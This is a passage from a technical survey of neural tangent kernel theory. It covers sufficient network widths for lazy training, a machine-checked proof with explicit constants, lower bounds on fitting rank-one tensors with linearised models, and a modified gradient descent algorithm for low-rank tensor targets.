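Chaudhari and Moura (2026), in *Bias-Only Training Dynamics in ReLU Networks*, analyze training without a bound on the eigenvalue. They train only the biases, the constants added to each neuron's input. The loss never increases, so over a training time T each bias moves at most a constant times T/√m. The number of neurons that switch between active and inactive on a given input may grow like √m, but their fraction shrinks like 1/√m, and so does the change in the kernel. The argument works for any fixed T, but the bound grows with T and eventually becomes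 useless. In the proof of Du and colleagues, the positive eigenvalue makes the errors decay fast enough that the total distance moved stays finite.

Du and colleagues also trained networks of several widths on 1,000 random points in 1,000 dimensions, with random numbers as labels. In wider networks, the error fell faster, a smaller fraction of neurons switched, and the maximum distance any weight vector moved was smaller. The theorem also covers random labels, so it cannot guarantee anything about accuracy on new inputs.

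### A machine-checked proof with explicit constants

The bounds above omit their constants. Zhu (2026), in *Verifying and Strengthening Neural Tangent Kernel Theory*, wrote the whole argument in Lean, a proof assistant that accepts a theorem only if it can verify every step, so every constant had to be explicit.

Zhu's network has the 1/√m factor and the symmetrised initialisation described earlier, so it starts as the zero function. Both layers train, but the biases stay fixed. The activation must be bounded and differentiable, with a bounded derivative that changes at a limited rate. This includes tanh, for which Zhu checked the conditions in Lean, and excludes ReLU. If the width is large enough, then with probability at least 1 − δ the gradient flow exists, is unique, and satisfies

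‖e(t)‖² ≤ exp(−λ₀t/2) ‖y‖².

The only assumption that restricts the data is λ₀ > 0. Zhu does not prove this in Lean for any particular distribution of starting weights, and it can fail. If every weight vector and bias starts at zero, the expected tanh kernel reduces to the inner products of the inputs, and its smallest eigenvalue is zero whenever n exceeds d.

Zhu estimated λ₀ numerically for ten random sets of 16 points on the unit sphere in 8 dimensions, and found values between 0.048 and 0.066. Take λ₀ = 0.05, with labels of typical size 1. The constants in the Lean theorem then give the following:

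- Each neuron moves at most 12n/(λ₀√m), which is 3,840/√m.
- If no neuron moves more than R, the Gram matrix changes by at most 14nR, which is 224R.
- The Gram matrix may change by at most λ₀/4, which is 0.0125, so R can be at most about 0.000056.

Combining the three gives √m > 6.9 × 10⁷, or about 4.7 × 10¹⁵ neurons. Zhu reports 2.5 to 5.4 × 10¹⁵, depending on which estimated eigenvalue goes into the formula. By comparison, 2 neurons have 18 trainable weights, more than the 16 labels. The symmetrised initialisation halves the number of distinct tangent features, so 4 neurons are needed for the features to outnumber the labels.

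Most of the required width comes from keeping the kernel stable during training. Making the starting Gram matrix close to its expectation takes 1.8 to 2.7 × 10⁸ neurons, at least ten million times fewer than stability requires. For 32 points in 16 dimensions, the starting condition requires 3.9 to 9.0 × 10⁸ neurons and stability requires 1.0 to 5.5 × 10¹⁶.

The stability requirement is m > (672 n²/λ₀²)². Here 672 is the product of the constants 12, 14 and 4 from the list above, and squaring it contributes a factor of about 450,000. The factor n⁴ contributes about 66,000, and 1/λ₀⁴ contributes 160,000. Slack in the worst-case constants therefore increases the required width as much as the dependence on n or on λ₀ does.

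The width bound grows as n⁴ here, compared with n⁶ for Du and colleagues. With a smooth activation, each entry of the Gram matrix changes by at most a constant times R, so the matrix changes in norm by at most n times the largest entry's change. For ReLU, Du and colleagues bound each entry's change only on average, so they sum the bounds over all n² entries.

Writing the proof in Lean also showed that the bound in the first step was looser than necessary. The standard concentration bound assumes that each pair of neurons always makes the largest possible contribution. Zhu used the average square of the contribution instead. For 16 points and an allowed error of 0.3 in the Gram matrix, this reduced the estimated width from 400,108 to between 7,499 and 11,225. The change does not help with the full theorem, because stability requires a much larger width. Zhu has not yet added the sharper bound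 to that theorem.

The estimate of the linearisation error also depends on how we measure the distance the parameters have moved. If we use the distance moved by the neuron that moved furthest, the network's second derivative can be of order √m, so the usual Taylor estimate of the error gets worse as the network widens. With the ordinary Euclidean distance over all parameters, the second derivative and the error are both of order 1/√m. Zhu stresses that the first calculation only rules out a method of proof, since training does not depend on the choice of distance.

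None of these widths is necessary for training to succeed. Zhu says they are far larger than those of any network in use, and that the theorem has narrow practical reach.

### How the sufficient width fell

The width bounds are hard to compare because they depend on different measures of the data. Zou and Gu (2019), in *An Improved Analysis of Training Over-parameterized Deep Neural Networks*, assume unit-length inputs that are all at least a distance φ apart. They prove that λ₀ is then at least of order φ/n², which turns the bound of Du and colleagues into n¹⁴/φ⁴. Zou and Gu's bound for two-layer ReLU networks is n⁸/φ⁴, up to logarithms. It comes from a better lower bound on the size of the gradient and a tighter estimate of the length of the training path. For deep ReLU networks, they reduce the best earlier bound from n²⁴/φ⁸ to n⁸/φ⁴, ignoring the dependence on depth.

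The comparison in terms of φ is a worst case. For random inputs in high dimensions, λ₀ does not shrink like 1/n², and the older bound n⁶/λ₀⁴ can be smaller.

Oymak and Soltanolkotabi (2019), in *Towards moderate overparameterization*, count parameters (md) instead of neurons (m). They draw the inputs at random from the unit sphere, with n between d and a constant times d², and train only the first layer. For softplus, log(1 + eᵘ), a smooth version of ReLU, it is enough to fit the training data that md is at least a constant times n². For ReLU they need √(md) to be at least a constant times n²/d, or a width of order n⁴/d³. The weight matrix moves a distance of order √n from its starting point, where its norm is about √(md). They also observe that, in practice, networks seem to fit any labels once the parameters outnumber the data points by a constant factor, and they leave open the gap between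 this and their bounds.

Two papers by Amit Daniely closed most of this gap for random data. *Neural Networks Learning and Memorization with (almost) no Over-Parameterization* (2019) is about memorising training data with about as many parameters as points. *Memorizing Gaussians with no over-parameterizaion via gradient decent on neural networks* (2020) covers Gaussian inputs.

Montanari and Zhong (2020), in *The Interpolation Phase Transition in Neural Networks*, proved that the neural-tangent model fits arbitrary labels once md exceeds n by a factor that is a power of log(md). They assume inputs drawn uniformly from a sphere, with n at least proportional to d and at most a fixed power of d. In their simulations with ReLU in 20 dimensions, the Gram matrix was singular while md was below n and abruptly became nonsingular as md passed n.

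The smallest eigenvalue stays away from zero because random inputs in high dimensions are nearly orthogonal. Two random unit vectors in 100 dimensions have an inner product of about 0.1 in size, and its fourth power is about 0.0001. The inner product of an input with itself is 1, as is its fourth power. The part of the kernel built from high powers of x·x′ is therefore close to a multiple of the identity matrix, which raises every eigenvalue. This requires an activation with high-degree parts, so a low-degree polynomial is not enough.

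Montanari and Zhong study the linearised model directly, so they do not have to show that a kernel stays stable. With a smooth activation, the theorem of Chizat and colleagues extends the result to full training if the network starts at zero and a large constant multiplies its output. A network with not many more than n/d neurons can then fit its data lazily. Most of the 10¹⁵ neurons in Zhu's example are therefore needed only because the example relies on width alone to make training lazy.

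| Result | Sufficient width, without constants and logarithms | Inputs | Activation | Value for n = 10,000 and d = 1,000, with λ₀ = φ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | n⁶/λ₀⁴ | unit length, no two parallel | ReLU | 10²⁴ |
| Zou and Gu | n⁸/φ⁴ | unit length, at least φ apart | ReLU | 10³² |
| Oymak and Soltanolkotabi | n⁴/d³ | random on the sphere | ReLU | 10⁷ |
| Oymak and Soltanolkotabi | n²/d | random on the sphere | softplus | 10⁵ |
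| Montanari and Zhong, linearised model only | n/d | random on the sphere | not a low-degree polynomial | 10 |
| Zhu | n⁴/λ₀⁴ | bounded length, λ₀ > 0 | smooth and bounded | 10¹⁶ |

The last column sets every constant to 1, so it only indicates how the bounds scale. Zhu's bound is the newest but is larger than several of the others, because Zhu's aim was to verify the classical argument.

*Label-NTK Alignments and A Tighter Convergence Bound in the NTK Regime* (2026) gives a sufficient width for gradient descent with a constant step size that grows as the inverse square of the kernel's smallest eigenvalue, instead of the inverse fourth power. Its main aim is a bound on training speed that matches real training curves.

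For deep networks, *Global Convergence in Deep Networks via the Second Law of Thermodynamics* shows that about n/λ neurons per layer, up to logarithmic factors, are enough to keep the smallest eigenvalue of the tangent kernel away from zero at random initialization. Here λ is the smallest eigenvalue of a related kernel matrix. The proof uses only the tangent features of the output weights. There is one such feature per neuron in the last hidden layer, so this method cannot work when that layer has fewer than n neurons.

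Classification can need far fewer neurons. According to *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent for Deep ReLU Classification* (2025), Ji and Telgarsky showed that for the logistic loss, a width that grows only like a power of log n is enough. This width cannot work for arbitrary labels, because a linear model with p features can produce every pattern of plus and minus signs on at most p points. The labels must therefore be ones that the tangent features separate easily.

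### Why arbitrary labels need md ≥ n

The table Φ of tangent features has p columns, so the linearised model's predictions on the training inputs fill at most p dimensions. If p is less than n, they form a thin slice of the n-dimensional space of possible labels, and labels chosen at random miss it with probability one. If only the first layer trains, p is md, so fitting arbitrary labels requires

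md ≥ n, or m ≥ n/d.

If both layers train, the condition is m(d + 1) ≥ n, which is nearly the same when d is large.

Whether a network can fit n training points depends on its number of trainable parameters. In the bias-only networks of Chaudhari and Moura, each of the m neurons has one. As long as no neuron switches on or off for any training input, the model is a least-squares regression on an n × m table of 0s and 1s showing which neurons are active on each input. It can fit any labels only if this table has rank n, which requires at least n neurons, whatever the input dimension. If neurons switch, the table changes and the model can fit other labels.

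The same count also gives a result about the original, non-linear network. If the gradient of the squared loss is zero, then Φᵀe = 0, where Φ contains the tangent features at the current weights. If Φ has rank n, the only solution is e = 0, so the network fits the data exactly. Du and colleagues credit Soudry and Carmon with a similar theorem, which says that when md ≥ n, every differentiable local minimum of a ReLU network has zero training error. The theorem does not prove that gradient descent reaches such a minimum.

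Non-linear models can sometimes fit n points with fewer than n parameters, as Misiakiewicz and Montanari note, but these solutions are typically sensitive to noise and hard to compute. The condition md ≥ n is strictly necessary only for the linearised model.

### Why the width falls with d for fixed n but grows like d^(l−1) for polynomials

For a fixed number n of training points, n/d falls as the input dimension d grows. This does not contradict the claim that lazy training needs d^(l−1) neurons, because that claim is about a different task.

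Wang and colleagues write the requirement as m ≥ n/d = d^(l−1), and the equals sign is easy to misread. It holds only because, in their problem, n is effectively of order d^l. They fit a tensor of order l, and every one of its d^l entries plays the part of a training point. (They cite Zou and Gu, among others, for the requirement, but what Zou and Gu prove is a sufficient width of n⁸/φ⁴.)

The same holds for polynomials. Determining the d^l/l! or so coefficients of a general degree-l polynomial takes at least as many samples, which brings back the d^(l−1)/l! neurons counted earlier. For degree three, the exact counts are:

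| Input dimension d | Neurons to fit 10,000 arbitrary labels | Samples to determine a general cubic | Neurons to fit that many arbitrary labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 220 | 22 |
| 100 | 100 | 171,700 | 1,717 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 167,167,000 | 167,167 |

In the second column, the sample size is fixed, and each neuron has more trainable weights as d grows. In the last column, the sample size grows like d³, faster than the number of weights per neuron.

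Using fewer samples does not avoid this problem, because the network then fits its training points without learning the cubic. Montanari and Zhong found that the neural-tangent model behaves like a polynomial regression of degree l when it has far more parameters than samples and n lies well between d^l and d^(l+1). They simulated a target in 20 dimensions that depended on a single direction of the input and had parts of degree one, two and four. Even with many more parameters than samples, the test error stayed well above zero when n was about d², as their theory predicts for the degree-four part.

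These counts concern every possible cubic, and a particular cubic with a single component might conceivably need far fewer neurons.

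## A rank-one tensor fitted by linearised training

A cubic with a single component is a function (u·x)³ for some vector u, and one neuron with the activation z³ represents it exactly. On average over the direction of u, lazy training still needs about as many neurons for this target as for an arbitrary cubic. Wang and colleagues proved this for every fixed degree l of three or more, stating the result in terms of tensors.

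### Symmetric tensors and their components

A tensor of order l is a table of numbers with l indices, each running from 1 to d. A vector has order one and a matrix has order two. A tensor is symmetric if reordering the indices of an entry never changes its value. The simplest symmetric tensors are built from a single vector u. The tensor u^⊗l has the product u_{i₁}·…·u_{i_l} as its entry with indices i₁, …, i_l. For u = (1, 2) and l = 3, its eight entries take only the values 1, 2, 4 and 8.

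A number times u^⊗l is a rank-one tensor. Every symmetric tensor is a sum of such terms, called components, and its rank is the smallest number of components needed.

Each symmetric tensor of order l corresponds to exactly one polynomial whose terms all have degree l, obtained by multiplying every entry by the matching coordinates of x and adding up. The tensor u^⊗l becomes (u·x)^l, which is the output of a single neuron with input weights u and activation z^l. *Geometry and Optimization of Shallow Polynomial Networks* (Arjevani, Bruna and colleagues, 2025) explains that a two-layer network with m such neurons can therefore represent the symmetric tensors of rank at most m and no others.

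The inner product of two tensors is the sum of the products of their matching entries, and the squared norm ‖T‖² is the inner product of T with itself. The rank-one tensors u^⊗l and v^⊗l have inner product (u·v)^l.

A d × d matrix has rank at most d, but tensors of order three or more can have a higher rank. According to Borsoi, Usevich and Clausel (2025), in *Low-Rank Tensor Decompositions for the Theory of Neural Networks*, almost every d × d × d tensor of complex numbers has rank d³/(3d − 2), rounded up, which is 3,356 at d = 100. Finding a decomposition with the fewest components is NP-hard in general, so an efficient method for all tensors is unlikely to exist. But a tensor decomposition with few components is usually unique, whereas a matrix of rank two or more splits into rank-one pieces in infinitely many ways.

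### How a network's loss contains tensor problems

A tensor problem may look remote from training a network with an ordinary activation, but the network's loss is made of such problems when the inputs are Gaussian. Ge, Lee and Ma (2017), in *Learning One-hidden-layer Neural Networks with Landscape Design*, proved this for a student network that learns from a teacher network. Let the teacher be Σᵢ aᵢ*σ(wᵢ*·x) and the student Σᵢ aᵢσ(wᵢ·x), with all weight vectors of length one. With unlimited data, the mean squared error is, up to a constant for label noise,

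Σₖ sₖ² ‖Σᵢ aᵢ*(wᵢ*)^⊗k − Σᵢ aᵢwᵢ^⊗k‖², with k = 0, 1, 2, ….

Each term is the loss of an order-k tensor problem, and all the terms share the same weight vectors. The numbers sₖ depend only on the activation.

The formula comes from expanding σ as Σₖ≥₀ sₖhₖ, where hₖ is the Hermite polynomial of degree k, normalised so that the hₖ are orthonormal under the standard Gaussian distribution. For unit vectors w and v, the average of hⱼ(w·x)hₖ(v·x) over standard Gaussian x is (w·v)^k if j = k and zero otherwise. Since (w·v)^k is the inner product of w^⊗k and v^⊗k, multiplying out the squared error leaves only inner products between tensors of the same order, which combine into the squared distances above.

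For ReLU, the squared weights sₖ² are 0.159, 0.25 and 0.080 for orders zero, one and two, 0.0066 for order four, 0.0020 for order six, and zero for all odd orders from three up. Orders zero to two account for about 98% of a ReLU neuron's mean square, so a student that fails on all the higher orders can still have a small error.

Recovering the teacher's weights is harder. Zhao notes that a student can match the low orders without finding the true weight vectors, which leaves the loss with bad local minima. Ge and colleagues trained ReLU students of the same width as the teacher, using fresh samples at every step, and the test error did not go to zero. When they kept only the second- and fourth-order parts of the student's activation, gradient descent found the teacher's weights in their experiments.

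### What lazy training can reach

Wang and colleagues study one order l in isolation. The model is T = Σᵢ aᵢwᵢ^⊗l with m components, and the loss is ½‖T − T*‖². For the lower bound, the target T* is u^⊗l, where u is a uniformly random unit vector, so ‖T*‖ = 1. The loss compares every entry of T with the noiseless target, so the lower bound is not due to a shortage of data.

They prove that lazy training needs on the order of d^(l−1) components before the expected loss can go to zero as d grows. Lazy training here means moving each wᵢ to wᵢ + bᵢ and keeping only the first-order terms in bᵢ. The proof has four steps.

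**The reachable tensors fill at most dm dimensions.** In polynomial form, the first-order change of (w·x)^l is l(w·x)^(l−1)(b·x). The linearised model can therefore reach only polynomials of the form

Σᵢ (wᵢ·x)^(l−1)(cᵢ·x),

where the wᵢ keep their starting values and the vectors cᵢ are free. There are m free vectors with d coordinates each, so these polynomials form a subspace S of dimension at most dm. The starting tensor lies in S too, as the choice cᵢ = aᵢwᵢ shows. A change in a coefficient aᵢ also stays inside S, so training the coefficients as well adds nothing.

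**The space of symmetric tensors is much larger.** A symmetric tensor has one free entry for each way of choosing l indices out of d, with repetition and regardless of order. That makes

C(d+l−1, l) = d(d+1)…(d+l−1)/l!

free entries, which is at least d^l/l!. The symmetric tensors perpendicular to S therefore form a subspace of dimension at least C(d+l−1, l) − dm.

This count alone is not enough, because the rank-one targets u^⊗l form a curved set with fewer than d dimensions, and such a set might lie close to S. The third step rules this out.

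**A random rank-one tensor has a part in every direction.** Let B be any symmetric tensor of norm one. Then the average of ⟨B, u^⊗l⟩² over u is at least

l! / (d(d+2)…(d+2l−2)).

To prove this, we replace u with a vector g of d independent standard Gaussians. The direction of g is a uniformly random unit vector, independent of the length ‖g‖. The average of ⟨B, g^⊗l⟩² is therefore the average of ‖g‖^(2l) times the average of ⟨B, u^⊗l⟩². The first factor is d(d+2)…(d+2l−2), which is the denominator above. It remains to show that the average of ⟨B, g^⊗l⟩² is at least l!.

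Expanding ⟨B, g^⊗l⟩² gives a sum over the indices i₁, …, i_l and j₁, …, j_l. Each term is two entries of B times a product of 2l coordinates of g. By Wick's theorem, the average of this product is the number of ways to divide its 2l factors into pairs so that both members of every pair have the same index.

Some pairings match every i with a j. There are l! of these, and because B is symmetric, each contributes the sum of the squared entries of B, which is 1. Every other pairing matches some of the i's with each other and equally many of the j's with each other. Its contribution is the squared norm of the smaller tensor obtained by summing B over the paired indices, so it cannot be negative, and the total over all pairings is therefore at least l!. For l = 3, there are 15 pairings, 6 of the first type and 9 of the second.

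**Adding up the unreachable directions.** The tensor in S closest to the target misses exactly the part of the target that is perpendicular to S. The squared norm of that part is the sum of ⟨B, u^⊗l⟩² over a set of perpendicular unit tensors B that span the unreachable directions. Each of them contributes at least the amount from the third step on average, so the expected squared error is at least

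(C(d+l−1, l) − dm) · l! / (d(d+2)…(d+2l−2)).

The loss is half of this. For fixed l and large d, the expression is close to 1 − l!·m/d^(l−1). If m grows more slowly than d^(l−1), the expected squared error tends to 1, the same as for a model that always outputs zero.

### The size of the error

With l = 3 and d = 10, the space of symmetric tensors has 220 dimensions and each component contributes at most 10 to S, so S can fill the space only if m is at least 22. At d = 100, as counted earlier, this takes at least 1,717 components for l = 3 and 44,213 for l = 4.

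Below the threshold, the error depends on how many directions the components cannot reach. With l = 3, d = 100 and m = 500, they reach at most 50,000 of 171,700 dimensions, leaving at least 121,700. Each of those contains on average at least 6/(100·102·104) of the target's squared norm, or about 5.7 millionths, so the expected squared error is at least about 0.69 of that squared norm. The table gives the same bound for other widths at d = 100.

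| Components m | Expected squared error, l = 3 | Expected squared error, l = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | at least 0.97 | at least 0.94 |
| 100 | at least 0.91 | at least 0.94 |
| 500 | at least 0.69 | at least 0.93 |
| 1,000 | at least 0.41 | at least 0.92 |
| 1,717 | no bound | at least 0.91 |
| 10,000 | no bound | at least 0.73 |
| 44,213 | no bound | no bound |

One component would represent the target exactly in every row.

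The bound is nearly tight for l = 3. The 9 pairings that the proof discards contribute nothing for most tensors B. They contribute only in the d directions that correspond to polynomials ‖x‖²(v·x), which together contain about 0.03 of the target's squared norm at d = 100. The true expected error therefore lies between 0.69 and 0.72 if the 500 starting vectors are in general position.

Wang and colleagues also plotted the bound for l = 4 at several values of d, against log_d m. The plot shows the formula above without the factor ½ in the loss, not results from a training run. The curves stay well above zero until log_d m comes near l − 1 = 3, and the drop moves closer to 3 as d grows. The drop moves slowly because the threshold is about d³/24, and the factor 24 matters at moderate d. The bound reaches zero at log_d m = 2.32 for d = 100 and 2.54 for d = 1,000.

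### How far the argument reaches

The proof compares the target with the best tensor in S, so a better optimiser, a longer run or a different step size cannot get below the bound as long as the model stays in S. The starting vectors need not be random, provided that their choice does not depend on u. The last two steps do not use the tensor structure of the model, so any linear model with p features fixed in advance obeys the same bound, with p in place of dm.

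Actual lazy training stays only approximately in S, because the components move slightly and add second-order terms. By a theorem of Chizat and colleagues, this changes the predictions by order 1/α over a fixed training time, where α is the output scale. A finite model can therefore beat the bound slightly, but it can beat it by a lot only if training stops being lazy.

The bound is an average over targets, and some individual targets are easy. Suppose one starting vector has length one and inner product q with u. That component alone can capture a fraction

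q^(2l) + l·q^(2l−2)(1 − q²)

of the target's squared norm. For l = 3, this is 91% at q = 0.9, 16% at q = 0.5 and 0.03% at q = 0.1. A random start at d = 100 typically has a q of about 0.1 in size, so a start much closer to the target requires prior information about u. One could get that information from the data, but then the features would depend on the data and the theorem would no longer apply.

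In the example with 500 components, the average squared error of 0.69 rules out a large majority of easy targets. Zero lies in S, so the best reachable tensor never has a squared error above 1. The average can therefore be 0.69 only if more than a third of all directions u leave a squared error above one half.

The proof treats l as a constant, and both the bound and the phrase "of order d^(l−1)" become less informative when l is large. At l = 10 and d = 10, the formula gives an error of only 0.09 for a model with no components, whose true error is 1. At l = 10 and d = 100, the threshold is about 4.3 × 10¹¹ components, more than two million times smaller than d^(l−1) = 10¹⁸. The factor 1/l! accounts for most of the difference.

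### Why about d^(l−1) components also suffice

The lower bound is zero at m = C(d+l−1, l)/d, but S may not fill the space there, because the contributions of different components might overlap. They do for l = 2, as the earlier example with two neurons in three dimensions showed.

A symmetric tensor B is perpendicular to everything component i can reach exactly when the gradient of B's polynomial is zero at wᵢ. So S is the whole space exactly when the zero polynomial is the only one of degree l whose gradient is zero at every starting vector. Requiring the gradient to be zero at one starting vector puts d linear conditions on the polynomial's C(d+l−1, l) coefficients. If as many of these conditions as possible are independent, C(d+l−1, l)/d starting vectors, rounded up, are enough.

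They are independent for vectors in general position, with a few exceptions. Alexander and Hirschowitz completed the proof in 1995, and Brambilla and Ottaviani give a self-contained version in *On the Alexander-Hirschowitz Theorem*. For l of three or more, the only exceptions are l = 3 with d = 5, and l = 4 with d = 3, 4 or 5, and each needs one more component.

The case l = 4 and d = 3 is an exception. Quartics in three variables have 15 coefficients, and requiring the gradient to vanish at five starting vectors imposes 15 conditions, so only the zero polynomial should satisfy them all. But a quadratic form in three variables has six coefficients, so some non-zero quadratic form vanishes at all five vectors. Its square is a non-zero quartic whose gradient also vanishes there, so five components do not suffice and six are needed.

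A random start is in general position with probability one, so the 22 components at d = 10 and the 1,717 at d = 100 are sufficient as well as necessary for the linearised model to fit every cubic target. At these widths the model has only as many parameters as the space of cubic targets has dimensions, so some eigenvalues of the kernel may be tiny and training may be slow. Wang and colleagues use the standard kernel argument to show that order d^(l−1) components are sufficient. *Neural Networks Learning and Memorization with (almost) no Over-Parameterization* similarly shows that two-layer networks of near-optimal size can learn polynomials.

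To follow its linearisation, the original non-linear model also needs a large output scale and an initial output of zero. Symmetrised initialisation makes the initial output zero but doubles the number of components, to 3,434 at d = 100.

The signs of the coefficients also matter because training may be unable to change them. Arjevani and colleagues prove that gradient flow keeps aᵢ² − ‖wᵢ‖²/l constant for every component. If this quantity is positive at the start, aᵢ can never pass through zero, so it keeps its sign. If l is even and all coefficients start positive, the model then remains a non-negative polynomial and cannot fit a negative target at any width. Training can therefore fail even when the tangent features span the whole space at the start, if the target is too far away for training to remain lazy.

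Yarotsky, Golikov and Gusev (2026), in *Gradient Flow Through Diagram Expansions*, look for the lazy regime in a model with no separate output scale. Each component is a product of l different vectors, and all their entries start as Gaussians with standard deviation ς. The target is the identity tensor, which has the entry 1 where all indices are equal and 0 elsewhere, and which d components can represent. As m and d grow, training is lazy under two conditions:

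- m·ς^l grows without bound, so that each entry needs to change by only a small fraction of its size to fit the target;
- d^(l−1)·m·ς^(2l) stays bounded, so that the starting output is not much larger than the target.

Dividing the square of the first quantity by the second gives m/d^(l−1), which must therefore grow without bound. Lazy training in this model needs many times d^(l−1) components, because the size of the starting entries must satisfy both conditions. Yarotsky and colleagues derive the conditions from formal power series, which they do not justify rigorously in general. Their predictions agree well with their experiments.

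If each component is instead a symmetric term w^⊗l with its coefficient fixed at +1, and l is even, their analysis suggests that there is no lazy limit. For l = 2, they prove that if the kernel is the same at the end of training as at the start, so is the output, because this model's kernel is built from the output matrix itself.

The Alexander–Hirschowitz theorem also gives the number of components needed to represent a tensor when training is unrestricted. With the same four exceptions, almost every symmetric tensor with complex entries is a sum of C(d+l−1, l)/d components, rounded up, and almost none is a sum of fewer. For l = 3 and d = 100, that is again 1,717. Lazy training therefore needs as many components to fit a rank-one target as it takes to represent a typical tensor. A method that exploits low rank could use far fewer. The modified gradient descent of Wang and colleagues needs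 a number that depends on the rank r and grows only logarithmically with d.

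## The same tensors fitted by full training

The d^(l−1) lower bound holds only while the components stay close to their starting vectors. Once they can move farther, gradient-based training can fit a rank-r target with a number of components that depends mostly on r. Wang and colleagues proved that order r^(2.5l) log d components are enough. Their algorithm is gradient descent with several additions, because two features of the loss surface make plain gradient descent hard to analyse.

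### The flat region around zero

Large starting weights make training lazy, so the obvious remedy is to start small. But the loss is very flat near zero. A component w^⊗l of length ρ has a gradient of order ρ^(l−1), so its length grows at a rate of about cρ^(l−1), where c measures how well the component lines up with the remaining error. Starting from length ρ₀, it takes a time of about

1/((l−2)·c·ρ₀^(l−2))

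to reach a length of order one. With c = 1 and ρ₀ = 0.001, this is 1,000 units of time for l = 3 and 500,000 for l = 4. For l = 2 the growth is exponential and takes about 7 units.

Wang and colleagues call zero a saddle point of order l. *Symmetry & Critical Points for Symmetric Tensor Decomposition Problems* (2023) describes third-order saddles that can make an optimiser stop and wrongly report a local minimum. It also finds that over-parametrisation can add directions along which the loss falls.

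### A bad minimum that extra components do not remove

For matrices, the case l = 2, the usual factorised loss has no bad local minima. For every l ≥ 3, Wang and colleagues construct a target that has one. The smallest case has l = 3 and two relevant coordinates. Written as a polynomial, the target is

x₁³ − 3x₁x₂².

Suppose all m components point along x₁ and together produce x₁³. The error, model minus target, is then 3x₁x₂². Tilting one component slightly towards x₂ turns it into (x₁ + εx₂)³/m, which contains the new term 3ε²x₁x₂²/m. This term has the same sign as the error, so it raises the loss. Tilting the other way gives the same term, because ε is squared. The tilt also creates an x₁²x₂ term, which a second component can cancel by tilting the opposite way, but the x₁x₂² terms always add. So no small movement of the components lowers the loss, however many there are.

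The loss at this point is 1.5, against 2 for a model that outputs zero. Three components can bring it to zero, because the target equals

(4/3)·[x₁³ + (−x₁/2 + (√3/2)x₂)³ + (−x₁/2 − (√3/2)x₂)³].

The three vectors are 120 degrees apart. The two missing ones have a negative first coordinate, so a component that starts near x₁ has to move far to reach either.

In *Vanishing Initialization Turns Diagonal Tensor Gradient Flow into Greedy Matching*, Yarotsky, Golikov and Gusev (2026) use the same tensor as a building block of another problem. They prove that the best single component leaves 3/4 of the tensor's squared norm unexplained, which is exactly the level of the bad minimum. Two components can get arbitrarily close to leaving 1/4, but only by growing without limit.

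One way to escape the minimum is to shrink one component to zero while growing another to compensate, which leaves the model's output unchanged. The component at zero can then grow in a useful direction. Gradient descent does not produce this step by itself because the gradient at the minimum is zero, so Wang and colleagues build it into their algorithm.

### The modified algorithm

The model is T = Σᵢ aᵢcᵢ^(l−2)uᵢ^⊗l, where each sign aᵢ is randomly +1 or −1 and cᵢ is normally set to 1/‖uᵢ‖. Each component then contributes aᵢ‖uᵢ‖² times the rank-one tensor of its direction, so doubling uᵢ quadruples the contribution, whatever the order l. With this degree-two parametrisation, small components grow exponentially, as they do for matrices, and the flat region around zero disappears. The bad minima remain, and Wang and colleagues construct one for this model too.

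The loss is ½‖T − T*‖² plus a regulariser, which amounts to λ times the sum of the squared lengths ‖uᵢ‖². Training runs as follows:

1. Start every uᵢ in a random direction with a tiny length δ.
2. At the beginning of each epoch, find the shortest component and replace it with a fresh random one of length δ.
3. Run gradient descent on the uᵢ for a fixed number of steps, updating the cᵢ after each step.

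The target's subspace S is the span of the r vectors that make up the target. A random vector in d dimensions has only a fraction √(r/d) of its length inside S, or about 1.4% for r = 2 and d = 10,000. To compensate, the algorithm also starts cᵢ at √(d(m + K)) times its normal value, where K is the number of epochs, and cuts it back once ‖uᵢ‖ exceeds 2√(m + K)·δ.

The algorithm is not given S, but it can use this threshold to detect when a component lies mostly in S. Wang and colleagues prove that, throughout training, the parts of the components that lie outside S have a combined length of at most √(m + K)·δ. A component twice that long must therefore have at least 87% of its length inside S.

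### Why a fresh component finds the target

The outside part stays small because the target has nothing outside S for a component to fit. Only the random restarts add length there, never gradient descent, which is why the algorithm holds the cᵢ constant while it computes the gradient.

The remaining error lies almost entirely inside S, so only the part of a fresh component inside S matters for its correlation with the error. The direction of that part is random in at most r dimensions, so the correlation is of order r^(−l/2), or about 0.35 for r = 2 and l = 3. With probability at least 1/5, the correlation is this large and has the sign that lowers the loss. For a random direction in all d dimensions, the correlation would be of order d^(−l/2), which is one in a million for d = 10,000 and l = 3. If each epoch made progress of that size, the number of epochs would depend heavily on d.

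As long as the correlation stays that large, the component's length inside S grows exponentially. The argument then splits into two cases.

- Suppose the correlation lasts for the whole epoch. The component would become enormous, but the regulariser rules this out. So the loss must already have fallen.
- Suppose the correlation disappears. The component's own movement can barely weaken it, so the rest of the model must have changed a lot. Gradient descent changes the model that much only when it is moving down a substantial slope, so again the loss must have fallen.

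Either way, an epoch lowers the loss by at least about ε⁴/(r^(2l) log(d/ε)) with probability at least 1/6, provided the error ‖T − T*‖ exceeds the target accuracy ε.

The dimension d enters only through its logarithm, because a new component starts at a length that is an inverse power of d and grows exponentially, reaching a useful length in time proportional to log d.

### Where the exponent 2.5l comes from

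The algorithm must discard a component in every epoch, which can raise the loss. The regulariser limits this increase by keeping the sum of the components' squared lengths below about 1/λ. The shortest of m components therefore has a squared length of at most about 1/(λm), and removing it raises the loss by at most that order.

For training to make progress, this cost must be smaller than the typical gain:

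1/(λm) < ε⁴/(r^(2l) log(d/ε)).

The proof sets λ to about ε/r^(l/2). Solving for m gives

m of order r^(2.5l) log(d/ε)/ε⁵.

If the target has norm one, the algorithm with this many components finds a tensor within ε of it with probability at least 0.99, using about r^(2l) log(d/ε)/ε⁴ epochs. The target's r vectors need not be linearly independent.

The large number of components serves mainly to make the shortest one so small that the algorithm can replace it with almost no effect on the fit, rather than to represent the target. If we set the hidden constants to one, the ratio of epochs to components is ε/r^(l/2), so the algorithm restarts about 3.5% of its components when r = 2, l = 3 and ε = 0.1.

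This was a large improvement on earlier mean-field analyses, which assumed nothing about the data. Applied directly to this problem, they would need a number of components exponential in d, far more than lazy training needs.

### How large the bound is

For r = 2, l = 3 and ε = 0.1, the factor r^(2.5l) is 181 and 1/ε⁵ is 100,000. With the hidden constants set to one, the bound is 18 million × log(d/ε). At d = 100 this is 125 million components, while the linearised model can fit every cubic target with 1,717. The bound falls below the linearised model's count once d exceeds about 37,000.

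The table gives this crossover for other cases, under the same assumption about the constants. The lazy count is the number of components at which the tangent features span all symmetric tensors of order l.

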